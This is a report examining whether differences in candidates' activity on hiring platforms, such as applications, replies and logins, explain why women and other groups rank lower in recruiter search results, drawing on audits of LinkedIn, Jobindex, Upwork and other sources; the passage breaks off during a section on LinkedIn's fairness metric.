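JobLeads, whose users differ from LinkedIn's, also found that the gap between men and women opens between looking at jobs and applying. BenefitsPRO reports that women clicked on JobLeads listings at 99% of men's rate, but among people who clicked on at least one job, 94% of men and 81% of women went on to apply for something. These percentages count people who applied at all, while LinkedIn's figure measures applications per job viewed.

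*Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts* (Nicks, Gesiarz and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the same LinkedIn research, women were more likely than men to get the jobs they applied for. Nicks and colleagues saw the same pattern at most of the employers they worked with. They could not compare the applicants' qualifications, but they suggest that women may be applying only for jobs they are fully qualified for. If so, a ranker trained to predict who will apply would score women lower, while one trained to predict which applications succeed would score them higher.

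*The Gender Application Gap* (Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) uses Danish government records, so it doesn't rely on a platform's own account. People on unemployment insurance in Denmark must use a government website to log the jobs they apply for, wherever they found them. The sample covers 2.9 million applications logged by 105,879 people who began claiming between September 2015 and September 2017 and found a job within a year.

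Fluchtmann and colleagues weighted the women in their sample so that, as a group, they resembled the men in education, work history and other respects. Women still applied for jobs that typically pay 4.5% less. This difference in applications accounted for 72% of the remaining gap in starting wages between similar women and men.

The Danish data can't show whether women send fewer applications, because claimants learn that logging 1.5 to 2 applications a week is enough to keep their benefits, and the average is just over 1.5. A platform that only counted applications would therefore record little difference between Danish women and men on benefits. A ranker that also learned from the type of job could still come to associate women with lower-paid work.

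*Gender and Academic Mobility* (Bisantis, 2025) studies a case in France without such a quota. It links everyone who completed a PhD there between 2009 and 2021 to all the academic posts open in their field in the first year they applied. Women applied for fewer posts than men, and over shorter distances. The paper is a preliminary draft about a single profession, but it covers every graduate, so differences in who joins a platform can't distort the result.

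### Bidding for freelance work

Workers on freelance marketplaces bid for jobs, much like applying for them. Kim and colleagues followed 63 women and 42 men on Upwork, one of the largest of these sites, through five rounds of surveys and interviews between 2019 and 2024. All had earned at least $1,000 on the site and had worked for employers based in the United States.

Kim and colleagues write that women bid more often than men and with less success. Their figures show women bidding more often only in the last round.

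| Round | Women's bids per week | Women's accepted bids | Men's bids per week | Men's accepted bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | not available | 5 | not available |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Women bid less often than men in each of the first four rounds, but women's bids rose from two to four a week while men's fell from five to two. The rough success rate, calculated as accepted bids divided by all bids, was about equal for women and men in rounds 2 and 3, at between 27% and 30%. It was about 9% for women and 20% for men in round 4, and about 13% and 25% in round 5.

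These numbers are uncertain because each comes from only 16 to 31 people. Only 25 people answered all five surveys, so some of the change over time may reflect who stayed in the study. By the last round, 42% of the women and 22% of the men said they were not actively looking for new jobs on the site.

The gender gap in working hours was the opposite of the gap in bids. In round 1, women worked a median of nine hours a week on Upwork and men five, so a ranker that rewarded hours would have favoured women, while one that rewarded bids would have favoured men. By round 5, the medians were one hour for women and five and a half for men, and each ranker would have favoured the other group. Calling one group "less active" therefore means little without specifying the activity.

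### Do women apply only when they meet every requirement?

A popular explanation for the application gap is that men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the requirements, while women apply only when they meet 100%. Rice (2014), in *Anecdata, or how McKinsey's story became Sheryl Sandberg's fact*, tried to find the research behind this claim. Sandberg attributed it in her 2013 book *Lean In* to an internal report at Hewlett-Packard. Her source was an article in the *McKinsey Quarterly*, a consulting firm's magazine, which mentioned internal research but cited nothing.

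Rice wrote to the article's first author, Georges Desvaux, who replied that the figure came from confidential interviews with senior executives and that he did not have the internal document. Rice also contacted Hewlett-Packard, without success. Another book that repeated the claim, *The Confidence Code*, cited a paper on Hewlett-Packard's supply chain that does not discuss women's applications. Rice concluded that the claim probably began as an executive's impression.

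Researchers have since tested it, and the differences they found are much smaller.

| | Women | Men | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular claim | 100% | 60% | Requirements met before applying |
| Lee (2018), five US studies | 79% | 72% | Share of the required skills people say they want before applying |
| Salwender and Stahlberg, two German studies | 76% | 73% | Match with the listed qualifications people say they need |
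| Nicks and colleagues | 55.7% | 52.1% | Average share of relevant experiences among people likely to apply |

Salwender and Stahlberg (2024), in *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified*, summarise Lee's work and add four studies. They also combine 11 results from Lee's work, their own, and that of Brown, a US researcher who did not find a difference in 2022. On average, women wanted to be better prepared than men by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small but consistent effect.

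Wanting to be better prepared did not reliably stop women from applying. In the first German study, 289 students saw a job advert and imagined that a CV meeting either six or all ten of its requirements was their own. Women were no less willing than men to apply with six. In the other three studies, a total of 807 people rated how likely they were to apply for a job and then ticked the requirements they met. Women who met more requirements were more willing to apply, while the link was weak among men. This difference between women and men came mainly from highly qualified men being less keen to apply than highly qualified women, rather than from less qualified women holding back, and it did not appear consistently in the separate studies.

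Nicks and colleagues ran the largest test, an online experiment with 10,468 people who had recently looked for work or expected to. Participants read an advert for a job that required general skills such as leadership and teamwork, and rated how likely they were to apply. They then answered questions about 70 specific work experiences, which the researchers used to measure how qualified they were. Men were more willing to apply than similarly qualified women, but only in the less qualified half of the sample.

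The figures of 55.7% for women and 52.1% for men are the average shares of the 70 experiences held by people who said they were likely to apply. The researchers describe them as the share of requirements that women and men "needed" to meet. That is misleading because neither figure is a threshold, since many likely applicants had less, and neither is a share of the requirements in the advert. The gap of 3.6 points is still meaningful as a comparison.

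In one experiment, 42% of qualified women and 56% of qualified men applied for an "expert" job when the advert described its requirements only vaguely, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (2024). This conflicts with the finding by Nicks and colleagues that qualified women and men were equally willing to apply. The two experiments differed in the type of job, the clarity of the advert and how researchers measured qualifications, and any of these might explain the conflicting results.

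The German studies and the one by Nicks and colleagues all used hypothetical applications. On real behaviour, Nicks and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that women were less likely than men to apply for jobs more senior than their current one. This agrees with what Jersin said about LinkedIn's data and supports the direction of the popular claim. It doesn't support the 60% and 100% figures, which aren't a sound basis for estimating how much a ranker underestimates women.

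### Replying to recruiters and building a network

A ranker trained on positive replies, such as LinkedIn's, depends on how often different groups answer recruiters. Public figures on response rates by group are hard to find. Jersin said men often engage more aggressively with recruiters, but gave no response rates. Jobindex, the Danish portal, got no answer from 71% of the candidates it contacted, but that figure isn't broken down by group.

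In Danish register data, Fluchtmann and colleagues could trace 53% of women's new jobs to an application the woman had logged, but only 41% of men's. They point to earlier evidence that men more often find work without a formal application, for instance through contacts or because an employer approached them. However, they had no reliable data on how often this happened in their sample, so the gap is only weak, indirect evidence that the men relied less on formal applications.

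Men have 46% more LinkedIn connections than women and add 26% more each month, according to LinkedIn data reported in Fortune's *White men still dominate networking* (2023). The magazine calls this "a nearly 2 to 1 ratio", but 46% more is closer to 3 to 2. If men kept adding 26% more connections each month, the gap in the totals would slowly shrink towards 26%.

White members also had 26% more connections than Latino members. This is one of the few figures on activity on a hiring platform by race.

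As a rough estimate, halving a candidate's connections halves the number of recruiters who can reach them through Recruiter Lite, because of its three-link limit. By the same reasoning, about a third fewer recruiters could reach a woman with an average network than a man with an average one, and about a fifth fewer could reach a Latino member than a white member. But the connection figures seem to be simple averages, which a few very well-connected people can raise. They may also reflect differences in seniority, industry and time spent on the site, so the gap between women and men in the same job could be smaller.

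### Why the groups differ

The reasons for low activity matter because inactive candidates are not always uninterested in a new job. Someone may rarely log in because she is happy in her job, which makes her a poor prospect for a recruiter, or because she looks after a parent in the evenings, in which case she may be very keen to hear about the right job.

Family care is the best-supported reason for women's lower activity on Upwork. A third of the women Kim and colleagues surveyed had started freelancing there for family reasons, compared with 5% of the men. The men mostly mentioned money. One mother could work only between 8:30 and 3:30, while her children were at school, and another woman answered clients from the hospital just after giving birth.

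Women in the study also worried that they would lose their "top-rated" status if they took a break. One lost hers after a break but wasn't sure the break was the cause. Kim and colleagues write that Upwork's algorithms favour people who engage frequently, but they base this on what freelancers told them, not on data from the platform. If the freelancers are right, spending time on care makes them less visible on the site.

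**Commuting** affects which jobs people apply for, and probably how many. Danish women sent a larger share of their applications than men did to part-time jobs, jobs closer to home and family-friendly employers, which all tend to pay less. Fluchtmann and colleagues also cite a Swedish study in which unemployed women said they wanted shorter commutes than men did, and a French study that attributes about 10% of the gender wage gap to commuting preferences. A woman who will travel for 20 minutes has fewer jobs to apply for than a man who will travel for an hour, even if she wants work just as much. A national platform that counts applications without adjusting for distance will rate her as less interested.

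**Expected discrimination** is harder to measure. A woman who thinks an employer is unlikely to hire her may sensibly apply elsewhere, which economists call self-fulfilling discrimination. The Danish data are consistent with some discrimination in hiring. After accounting for where people applied, Fluchtmann and colleagues found that women were still under-represented in the industries and occupations where earlier studies had found discrimination against them, and over-represented where those studies had found discrimination in their favour. But they found no direct evidence that expecting discrimination had changed where women applied. The only explanation they found support for was differences in what people want from a job besides pay, and they note that their data are not well suited to testing the others.

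**Confidence** gets more attention than the evidence justifies. In a 2014 survey described by Salwender and Stahlberg, people explained why not meeting the qualifications had kept them from applying for a job. Lack of confidence was the least common reason, given by 10% of women and 12% of men. The gap was larger for fear of failing, which 22% of women and 13% of men mentioned. However, people may not recognise or admit low confidence.

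Nicks and colleagues found that men gave themselves higher ratings than similarly qualified women for how well they met a job's requirements overall, but women gave themselves slightly higher ratings when they considered each requirement separately. The researchers suspect that men were overconfident, though they could not rule out that women underestimated themselves. Candidates who hold back may miss interviews they could have got. Salwender and Stahlberg cite a recruiting company's analysis in which candidates who met half of the requirements were as likely to get an interview as those who met all of them, and women needed to meet only 40%.

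Past rejection could discourage people from applying again, but the Upwork figures don't show this. Women's success rate fell between rounds 3 and 4, and they bid more afterwards, perhaps because they needed more attempts to win the same amount of work. The figures could miss discouragement, though, because people who had given up on the site would be less likely to bid or answer a survey about it.

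**Digital access** is an obvious explanation for low activity among older people, but the Barcelona data can't be used to test it because they include no older candidates. National records do show how much activity depends on the rules. In Denmark, where claimants risk losing their benefits, 96% log at least one application on the government site. In France, only about a fifth of unemployed people send any applications through the public employment service's platform, according to research cited by Fluchtmann and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable because the Danish site also records applications made elsewhere. But the French figure means that a ranker using activity on the public platform would have no data on the applications of about four in five unemployed people, many of whom may be searching hard elsewhere.

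## Do employers' search results under-represent some groups, and is activity the reason?

Audits of real platforms mostly find that women appear lower in the results than men, or less often than their share of the pool would predict, though many of the gaps are small. Nobody has measured how much activity contributes to these gaps, because outside auditors can see the order of the results but not the logins, replies and scores that produced it. One older study recorded an activity signal, the date candidates last updated their résumés, which barely differed between women and men.

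### Women on the first pages of LinkedIn's results

The main independent evidence on LinkedIn comes from Behzad and colleagues, who searched for candidates as a recruiter would and recorded the order of the results, without LinkedIn's knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York State and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty of the searches were plain job titles, such as "civil engineer" or "paralegal", and the team kept the first 200 names from each. The other 38 were detailed searches that imitated real recruiting. The team took requirements from LinkedIn job adverts, had a language model turn them into search terms, and adjusted the terms until the list of matches was short enough to collect in full.

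The researchers never opened a profile, because LinkedIn adjusts later results based on what a recruiter clicks. They inferred gender mostly from first names, using US Social Security records, and their labels agreed with human judgement for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked. For each detailed search, they compared women's share of the top places with their share of the whole list.

In nearly every detailed search, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, the first page a recruiter sees. The gap shrank further down, and Behzad and colleagues describe almost no gender skew after about place 75. Their averages follow this pattern less clearly. The table shows average skew, where 0 means parity and a negative value means under-representation.

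| | First 25 | First 50 | First 75 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, detailed searches | −0.144 | −0.095 | −0.093 | −0.090 |
| Men, detailed searches | 0.040 | −0.006 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Women, job-title searches | −0.253 | −0.111 | −0.109 | −0.104 |
| Men, job-title searches | 0.012 | −0.060 | −0.044 | −0.046 |
| Women, random order | −0.105 | −0.089 | −0.100 | −0.072 |
| Men, random order | −0.064 | −0.063 | −0.043 | −0.037 |

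A skew of −0.144 means that women held about 87% of their proportional share of the first page, and −0.253 means about 78%. But women also had a negative skew when the researchers put the candidates in random order, partly because the measure uses a logarithm, so a shortfall lowers the skew more than an equal surplus raises it. If women are 40% of the pool, a page with 30% women has a skew of −0.29 and a page with 50% women has a skew of +0.22. The average is −0.03, even though women got their proportional share across the two pages. Some people on the lists also have no gender label, which probably contributes by lowering the recorded share of both groups.

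In the detailed searches, women's share of the first page was on average 4.6 percentage points below their share of the list, compared with 2.7 points below when the list was in random order. The difference of 1.9 points suggests that women lost about one place on a first page of 25 in every two searches because of the ranking, and men gained about as much. This comparison is rough because the random lists combine both kinds of search and the results varied widely from search to search.

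Behzad and colleagues also compared the lists with the average LinkedIn reported after it began correcting for gender, a skew of −0.011 for the worse-off gender in the top 100. The audit's averages were −0.360 in the first 25 places and −0.213 in the first 100, and their differences from LinkedIn's figure were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the lists did not meet the standard LinkedIn had reported. It is weaker evidence that women rank below where a neutral order would put them, because chance alone produces some shortfall on this measure. A random page of 25 from a pool with 40% women would average about −0.2.

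The fading of the gap further down the list is also weaker evidence than it looks for the researchers' view that LinkedIn still adjusts for gender. Any list approaches the make-up of its pool as the reader moves down, and some of these pools were small. Six of the eight searches that the team chose for their nearly complete data returned fewer than 200 people, and one returned 111. The top 100 in that search leaves out only 11 people, so it can hardly differ much from the whole.

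### Who the LinkedIn audit leaves out

The team used Recruiter Lite because the full product requires an established company, a meeting with a LinkedIn representative and a fee of many thousands of dollars a year. Recruiter Lite hides the names of people more than three links away from the user. The team dropped these people from the results and set aside any search in which they made up more than 15%. This excluded carpenters, with 125 of the first 200 people hidden, and retail salespeople, with 93 of the first 200. The most reliable results come from 12 searches with under 1% hidden, and 11 of these were for technology, data or app-design jobs. The audit therefore provides little evidence about manual or shop work.

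When the team compared the job-title searches with national workforce figures, women were under-represented near the top of the results for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were under-represented for human resources managers and interior designers. National figures are a crude standard for New York, but the team found a similar pattern when it used the gender mix of the first 200 results instead.

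The findings on race are too uncertain to support a conclusion. The team inferred race from names, and the labels agreed with human judgement only 72% of the time, even with just two categories (non-Hispanic white and everyone else). Neither category was consistently under-represented relative to the make-up of the lists themselves. White candidates were under-represented in nearly all the job-title searches relative to national workforce figures, but those figures do not show the racial mix of New York's workforce.

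### Candidates who drop out between days

The researchers repeated many of the searches on five consecutive days and measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top places on one day who were no longer there on a later day. In the detailed searches, 45% of the women and 38% of the men on the first page had left it a day later. After four days, 71% of the women and 66% of the men had left.

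Using 48 job-title and detailed searches and allowing for the number of days that had passed, the researchers estimated that women's churn was 7.1 percentage points higher than men's in the first 25 places and 3.7 points higher in the first 50. They found no difference in the first 75 or 100. The gap in the first 50 seems to come from the job-title searches, since in the detailed searches 26% of both women and men left the first 50 from one day to the next. The measure itself doesn't produce a gender gap, because women and men dropped out of randomly ordered lists at about the same rate.

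If a recruiter found ten promising women on Monday and came back on Tuesday to write to them, four or five would be further down the list. Some of this turnover is deliberate, because recruiters who repeat a search want to see new names, although candidates benefit from staying visible. The concern is that the turnover affects women more than men.

Unequal activity could cause this. If LinkedIn's score rises when people log in and falls while they are away, daily users will hold a steady rank while weekly users move up and down. Alternatively, women on the first page may rank closer to the bottom of it, where a small reshuffle is enough to push them off. Some may have found jobs, or LinkedIn may have rotated names to show recruiters new candidates. Behzad and colleagues could not tell these causes apart.

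The auditors could not separate activity from other causes of the first-page gap between women and men. They saw only the order of the list, not the separate estimates of fit and responsiveness behind it, and Recruiter Lite didn't show them who was "open to work". They collected data on candidates' experience, education and skills, but their analysis compared only the shares of women and men, so differences in qualifications may explain part of the gap.

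LinkedIn adjusts the order of results for gender after scoring, so the audit measured only what remained after that adjustment, which makes the cause harder to find. Activity could have a much larger effect on the scores than the half a place per page in the final lists, and the adjustment would hide most of it.

### A recommender trained on replies

Kaya and Bogers had the kind of data that LinkedIn's auditors lacked, because Kaya works for Jobindex and could analyse the company's logs. Jobindex's recruiters fill vacancies for employers by searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a recommender has offered them 100 candidates at the start of each job. They can look through these or go straight to their own search. Over 27 months, they looked at the recommendations for 37,070 of 58,765 jobs and skipped them for the rest.

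This allows a comparison of the recommender alone, recruiters alone, and recruiters who used both. The table shows women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1 means equal chances and 0.70 means women's chance was 70% of men's.

| Stage | Recommender alone | Recruiters alone | Recruiters who checked the recommendations first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 100 recommended | 0.64 | – | 0.66 |
| In the top recommendations, cut to the number contacted | 0.70 | – | 0.71 |
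| Seen by the recruiter | – | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Opened by the recruiter | – | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Contacted | – | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Results were least balanced when recruiters used only the recommender and most balanced when they used both the recommender and their own searches. Among recruiters who used both, the ratio was 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from the recommended list and 0.88 for those they then found through their own searches. The ratio rose at each step from seeing a profile to contacting its owner. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention leads to fairer choices.

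The recommendations may not have caused the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. Recruiters chose when to consult them, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of jobs differ. The comparison within the 37,070 jobs is more reliable. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the top recommendations for those jobs, the ratio would have been 0.71 instead of 0.85.

Activity could affect this system's rankings through its training data, which came from candidates' feedback. Of the people contacted, 71% did not answer. If women replied less often and the recommender treated a missing reply as a bad match, it would learn to rank women lower. It had no other obvious way to favor active candidates, since it compares only texts.

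Two of the study's results are evidence against this explanation. When recruiters ignored the recommendations, they used a standard keyword search with no AI ranking. The profiles they saw in those searches had a ratio of 0.69, almost the same as the 0.70 for the top recommendations. So a system that did not learn from replies produced about the same imbalance. The most likely reason is the mix of vacancies, since these ratios compare the selected candidates with every CV online rather than with those that suited each job.

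If women on Jobindex were less likely than men to answer positively, jobs for which recruiters contacted relatively more women should have brought in fewer positive answers. Those jobs brought in very slightly more, with a correlation of 0.067, which explains less than half a percent of the variation. This makes a large gap between women's and men's replies less likely, but it doesn't prove that they were equally responsive, because jobs differ in many other ways that affect replies.

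The mix of vacancies cannot explain everything. Kaya and Bogers also compared the people recruiters contacted with everyone who had a CV in the same job category, a group closer to the pool of qualified candidates. Recruiters contacted women with CVs in the electrician category at 59% of the rate for men, and those in telecommunications at 37%. Even in childcare, where most CVs belong to women, the figure was 73%. Women were contacted at a higher rate than men in some categories, including executive management (139% of men's rate) and medical secretarial work (243%). These figures combine the recommender's suggestions with the recruiters' choices, so it isn't possible to tell from them which of the two caused the gaps.

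### The one audit that measured activity

*Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is the only audit here that measured an activity signal for each candidate, and one of the oldest. It studied the search tools that Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder then offered to employers. The study collected results for 35 job titles in 20 US cities, covering about 855,000 candidates, according to the abstract on beSpacific. Controlled experiments showed that none of the sites used a candidate's inferred gender directly.

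Chen and colleagues then tested whether men still ranked higher than women after controlling for what the site showed about each candidate, such as how well their job title matched the search, their education, their experience and when they last modified their résumé. They fitted 12 models, covering each site, the top 100 and top 1,000 results, and both the full set of candidates and a subset in which women and men had closely matching profiles.

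Men ranked slightly higher than women in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. A man's place number was 1% to 5% lower than that of a woman with the same visible characteristics, so if she were 100th, he would be between 95th and 99th.

On Indeed, résumé dates affected candidates' rank in search results far more than gender did. With everything else equal, going from the oldest résumé in a list to the newest cut a candidate's rank number to about a quarter, for example from 200th to 49th. The same change would move a candidate from 200th to about 174th on Monster and about 182nd on CareerBuilder.

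A large reward for recent activity harms a group only if that group is less active, and on this measure women were not. If 0 stands for the oldest résumé in a list and 1 for the newest, the averages were:

| | Men | Women | Effect of the difference on women's place number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 0.507 | 0.502 | about 0.8% worse |
| Monster | 0.510 | 0.517 | about 0.1% better |
| CareerBuilder | 0.500 | 0.503 | under 0.1% better |

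The last column shows the difference in dates multiplied by the weight each site's ranking gave to dates in the top 1,000 results. Even on Indeed, the product is less than one place in 100.

Characteristics other than activity explained more of the gap between men and women. Among CareerBuilder's top 1,000 results, men ranked 210th on average and women 248th. When the researchers compared women and men with the same job title, city and education and similar experience and résumé dates, the averages were 290 and 291. Most of the original gap therefore came from the cities and jobs for which women and men appeared in searches, and from their qualifications.

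These results separate only one kind of activity, résumé updates, from the other causes. The researchers could not see logins or replies to recruiters, and a candidate can do both often without updating their résumé. The small advantage for men that remained in the models could come from this hidden activity or from something else the sites did not display. The platforms have also changed since 2018. Indeed now says that it matches candidates partly by how recently they visited, and the gap between women and men could be larger on that measure.

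### Gaps that arise without any difference in activity

Two other studies found gaps that unequal activity cannot explain. One of them, *Monitoring hiring discrimination through online recruitment platforms* (Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler, 2021), tracked what recruiters did with the profiles they saw on the website of the Swiss public employment service. It covered more than 450,000 searches between March and December 2017. According to *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*, a summary from the Swiss National Science Foundation, those searches led to 16.9 million profiles. Recruiters opened 3.4 million of them and contacted some.

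LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021) describes a study that used machine learning to account for everything relevant that recruiters could see about a candidate. Recruiters still contacted people from immigrant and ethnic minority groups 4% to 19% less often than people from the majority, depending on their country of origin. Women were 7% less likely to be contacted in male-dominated occupations, and men faced a similar disadvantage in female-dominated ones. Extensive work experience did not make up for the disadvantage of minority candidates.

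Activity is an unlikely cause of these differences, because a recruiter looking at two profiles with the same information can't know that one owner logs in more often. The result concerns recruiters' choices, though, not how the website selected and ordered the profiles.

It also shows how prejudice could be mistaken for an activity gap. Suppose women and men answer recruiters equally often, but recruiters write to 100 men and only 93 women. If a third of each group answers positively, the platform records 33 positive replies from men and 31 from women. An analyst who counts only replies would conclude that women are less responsive, when the whole difference comes from women receiving fewer messages.

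Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, kept activity equal across job seekers. They studied which jobs China's four largest job boards recommended to candidates, not which candidates employers saw. In 2020 and 2021 they created 2,240 fictitious job seekers, in pairs that were identical except for gender and a name to match it. They recorded the jobs recommended to each profile before it had clicked on anything. Over the next six weeks, every profile applied to its top ten recommendations on three occasions.

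About 88% of the jobs were the same for both members of a pair. Among the rest, jobs recommended only to men paid 1.5% more, asked for about two more months of experience, and were more often at large companies. Across all recommendations, the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less. The largest difference was in the wording. Adverts shown only to women were more likely to ask for patience or carefulness, or to mention facial features.

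Nearly all of these differences appeared in the first set of recommendations. The profiles had no activity yet and differed only in gender, so the boards must have used gender itself, which China allows. This shows that a platform can treat women and men differently when their activity is identical, but it is weak evidence about platforms such as LinkedIn that don't use gender as an input to their algorithms.

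The experiment is more relevant to where activity gaps come from. The share of jobs that only one member of a pair saw rose from 9.7% at the start to 17.6% at the end, and the difference in stereotypically female wording more than doubled, perhaps partly because each profile had applied to the jobs it was shown. Zhang and Kuhn point out that recommendations like these can make women and men appear to choose different jobs when they are only shown different ones. A system that ranked candidates for employers and learned from those applications would treat the job boards' choices as the candidates' own.

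The evidence for this growth is limited. Differences in pay, experience and company size did not widen over the six weeks. Recruiters were viewing the profiles throughout, and female profiles that got more views were later shown jobs with more stereotypically female wording. When the researchers compared lists collected seconds apart, before and after a round of applications, no difference in job characteristics grew by a statistically significant amount.

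### How much of the gap is due to activity?

These studies can't measure how much of the under-representation comes from differences in activity. The most direct claim is still MIT Technology Review's (2021), which attributed LinkedIn's original gender gap to men seeking new opportunities more aggressively but gave no numbers. *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's employment agency, could not separate the possible causes, as was also the case for LinkedIn's auditors. It could not determine whether the gender differences between sectors came from candidates' preferences, the available vacancies or the platform's matching.

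Differences in activity could be large enough to produce the skews found in the LinkedIn audit. In LinkedIn's 2019 data, women were 16% less likely than men to apply for a job they had viewed. If women were half of the qualified pool and a ranker gave out the top places in proportion to applications, women would get 0.84 ÷ 1.84, or 45.7%, of those places. That is a skew of −0.09, as large as the average skews in the audit's top 100. But a real ranker would combine applications with many other signals, and small differences in qualification or in recruiters' past choices could produce the same skew, so the match in size is weak evidence that activity is the cause.

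Measurements suggest that activity plays a smaller role, at least outside LinkedIn. Résumé dates accounted for less than 1% of women's rank on three older search engines, and Jobindex's data show no sign that contacting more women brings fewer positive replies. Neither result covers logins, which some platforms reward directly, or rankers that score responsiveness separately.

Re-sorting old searches would be the quickest way for a platform to measure the direct effect of activity. If LinkedIn keeps its separate estimates of fit and responsiveness for past searches, it could re-rank the same candidates by fit alone and compare the lists. Suppose women are half of the pool, hold 38 of the top 100 places in the real ranking, and would hold 44 if only fit counted. The responsiveness estimate then accounts for six of the 12 missing places, and the other six have some other cause. LinkedIn would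 have to compare the lists before applying its gender correction, which would otherwise hide the difference. The comparison would still underestimate the effect if the fit estimate was trained on replies, since activity would then affect both estimates.

Test profiles would let outsiders measure the effect of activity without seeing the platform's scores. Zhang and Kuhn gave paired profiles the same activity and varied gender. An auditor could instead create two identical profiles and log in to one every day and the other once a month. The difference in their positions would show how far a month's absence lowers a candidate in the results, and data on how often women and men log in would show how much this affects each group. Behzad and colleagues wanted to run experiments with invented profiles, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks prevented them. They ask the company to let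 researchers create test accounts that real recruiters never see, document its ranking better, and provide more detailed statistics on its members.

Reply rates by group would be the easiest figures to publish. A platform would need to report how many messages women and men each received, opened, and answered positively. If women opened fewer messages but accepted just as often after reading one, a ranker trained on replies would underestimate their interest. If women received fewer messages, the cause would be the recruiters or the ranking. Jobindex already records who its recruiters contacted and how each person responded, and it can infer most candidates' gender, so it could produce much of this breakdown.

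## Is it unfair, or unlawful, to rank people by how likely they are to respond?

Ranking candidates by responsiveness is easy to defend when a low score reflects a wish to be left alone, but hard to defend when it reflects a lack of free time or a run of bad offers. Platforms can rarely tell which from activity data. So far, the law gives little protection to people whom ranking software passes over. The EU's rules on hiring software will cover them, but only from December 2027, and New York City's rules leave them out. A platform that reorders candidates by gender or race takes a legal risk, especially in the United States. Using gender or race data only to measure gaps between groups is less risky.

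### Why platforms rank by responsiveness

Recruiters have limited time and attention. At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, they contacted about 23 candidates per job, of whom three or four answered positively. If a ranker doubled the rate of positive answers, recruiters could get the same result from about 12 messages. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025), one Jobindex recruiter said that "around CV number 20, I would get distracted".

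Candidates can also benefit from this ranking. If ten of the 25 people on the first page do not want to change jobs, they take places that ten interested people could have had. People who are happy in their jobs may prefer not to hear from recruiters.

These arguments justify giving responsiveness some weight, but not a lot. Suppose a recruiter needs one accountant and writes to the 23 best-qualified people, each with a 15% chance of answering positively. The chance that nobody does is 0.85 to the power of 23, or about 2%. Favouring responsive people would save her some effort, but it would barely improve her chance of finding someone, and it could push the best accountants off her list. If only six people matched her search, the chance of no positive answer would be 38%, but she could write to all six, so their order would hardly matter.

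### What a low score can hide

Whether someone replies depends on their circumstances as well as their interest. The mother on Upwork who could work only while her children were at school had less time to answer messages than someone with free evenings.

A candidate's likelihood of responding also depends on how recruiters have treated them. On the Swiss public employment website, for example, recruiters wrote less often to people from immigrant and ethnic minority groups than to others with the same visible information. Someone who gets fewer messages, or worse ones, has less reason to open the next. A ranker trained on replies would place that candidate lower because of the recruiters' behaviour.

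Activity is also a poor measure of skill, since answering recruiters quickly is not part of an accountant's job. Response speed can still matter in shift work, where a care home that needs a nurse tonight has good reason to first ask the people who usually answer within the hour, even though replying quickly doesn't make them better nurses.

Candidates who rank low because of their activity don't find out. An applicant who is turned down can ask why, and several job seekers told Kaya and Bogers that a fair process includes a rejection with reasons. A candidate ranked 300th in a recruiter's search gets no rejection and doesn't know the search took place. Kaya and Bogers found their interviewees through a survey of 246 job seekers, in which 30% said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work and 20% did not know whether they had.

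### Three equally skilled accountants

Marta, Helen and Dean are hypothetical payroll accountants with the same skills and experience. A recruiter is filling a job that pays more than any of them earns now. None of them has logged in for a month or answered the last four recruiters who wrote. The ranker gives each of them 0.8 for qualification and 0.1 for responsiveness. A less qualified accountant who answers most messages gets 0.5 and 0.6. If the ranker multiplies the two scores, this accountant gets 0.30 and ranks above the other three, who each get 0.08.

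Marta ignores recruiters because she likes her job and doesn't want to leave. Her low score for likelihood of responding is accurate, does her almost no harm, and saves the recruiter from sending her a message.

Helen wants to leave her job, but she works full time and looks after her father. She opens the site about once a month, and by then recruiters have usually filled the jobs they wrote to her about. The ranker correctly predicts that she probably won't answer this week, but its score would be wrong as a measure of her interest, because she would reply to a recruiter who could wait a few weeks.

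Dean used to answer every recruiter's message, but he stopped because the jobs paid less than his own or were two hours away. His response score reasonably predicts how he would treat another offer like those, but he now ranks low for a better job because earlier recruiters sent him unsuitable ones.

The usual defence of responsiveness therefore justifies ranking Marta low, but not Helen or Dean. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, because the ranker already predicts correctly that all three are unlikely to reply. Asking them directly whether they want to move would distinguish Marta from the others. LinkedIn's "Open to Work" setting lets people say that they do, though they may leave it off for fear that their employer will notice.

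If women and men were equally likely to be in each of the example's three positions, ranking by responsiveness would be unfair to individuals but wouldn't disadvantage either group. But it ranks women who want to move lower if women are more often in Helen's position. The Upwork study suggests this is possible, since far more women than men had started freelancing there for family reasons.

### LinkedIn's test for a fair model

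LinkedIn's stated aim is equal opportunity for equally qualified people. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, turned this aim into a test while working at the company. They distinguish opportunities that LinkedIn controls, such as a place in a list or a job notification, from outcomes that depend on what people do, such as an application. Under their definition, a model is fair if two equally qualified people get the same score, because people with the same score get the same opportunities on average.

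Yu and Saint-Jacques wanted a measure of only the bias a model adds. If men and women arrive on the platform with different preferences or qualifications, the measure should not count that difference as bias added by the model.

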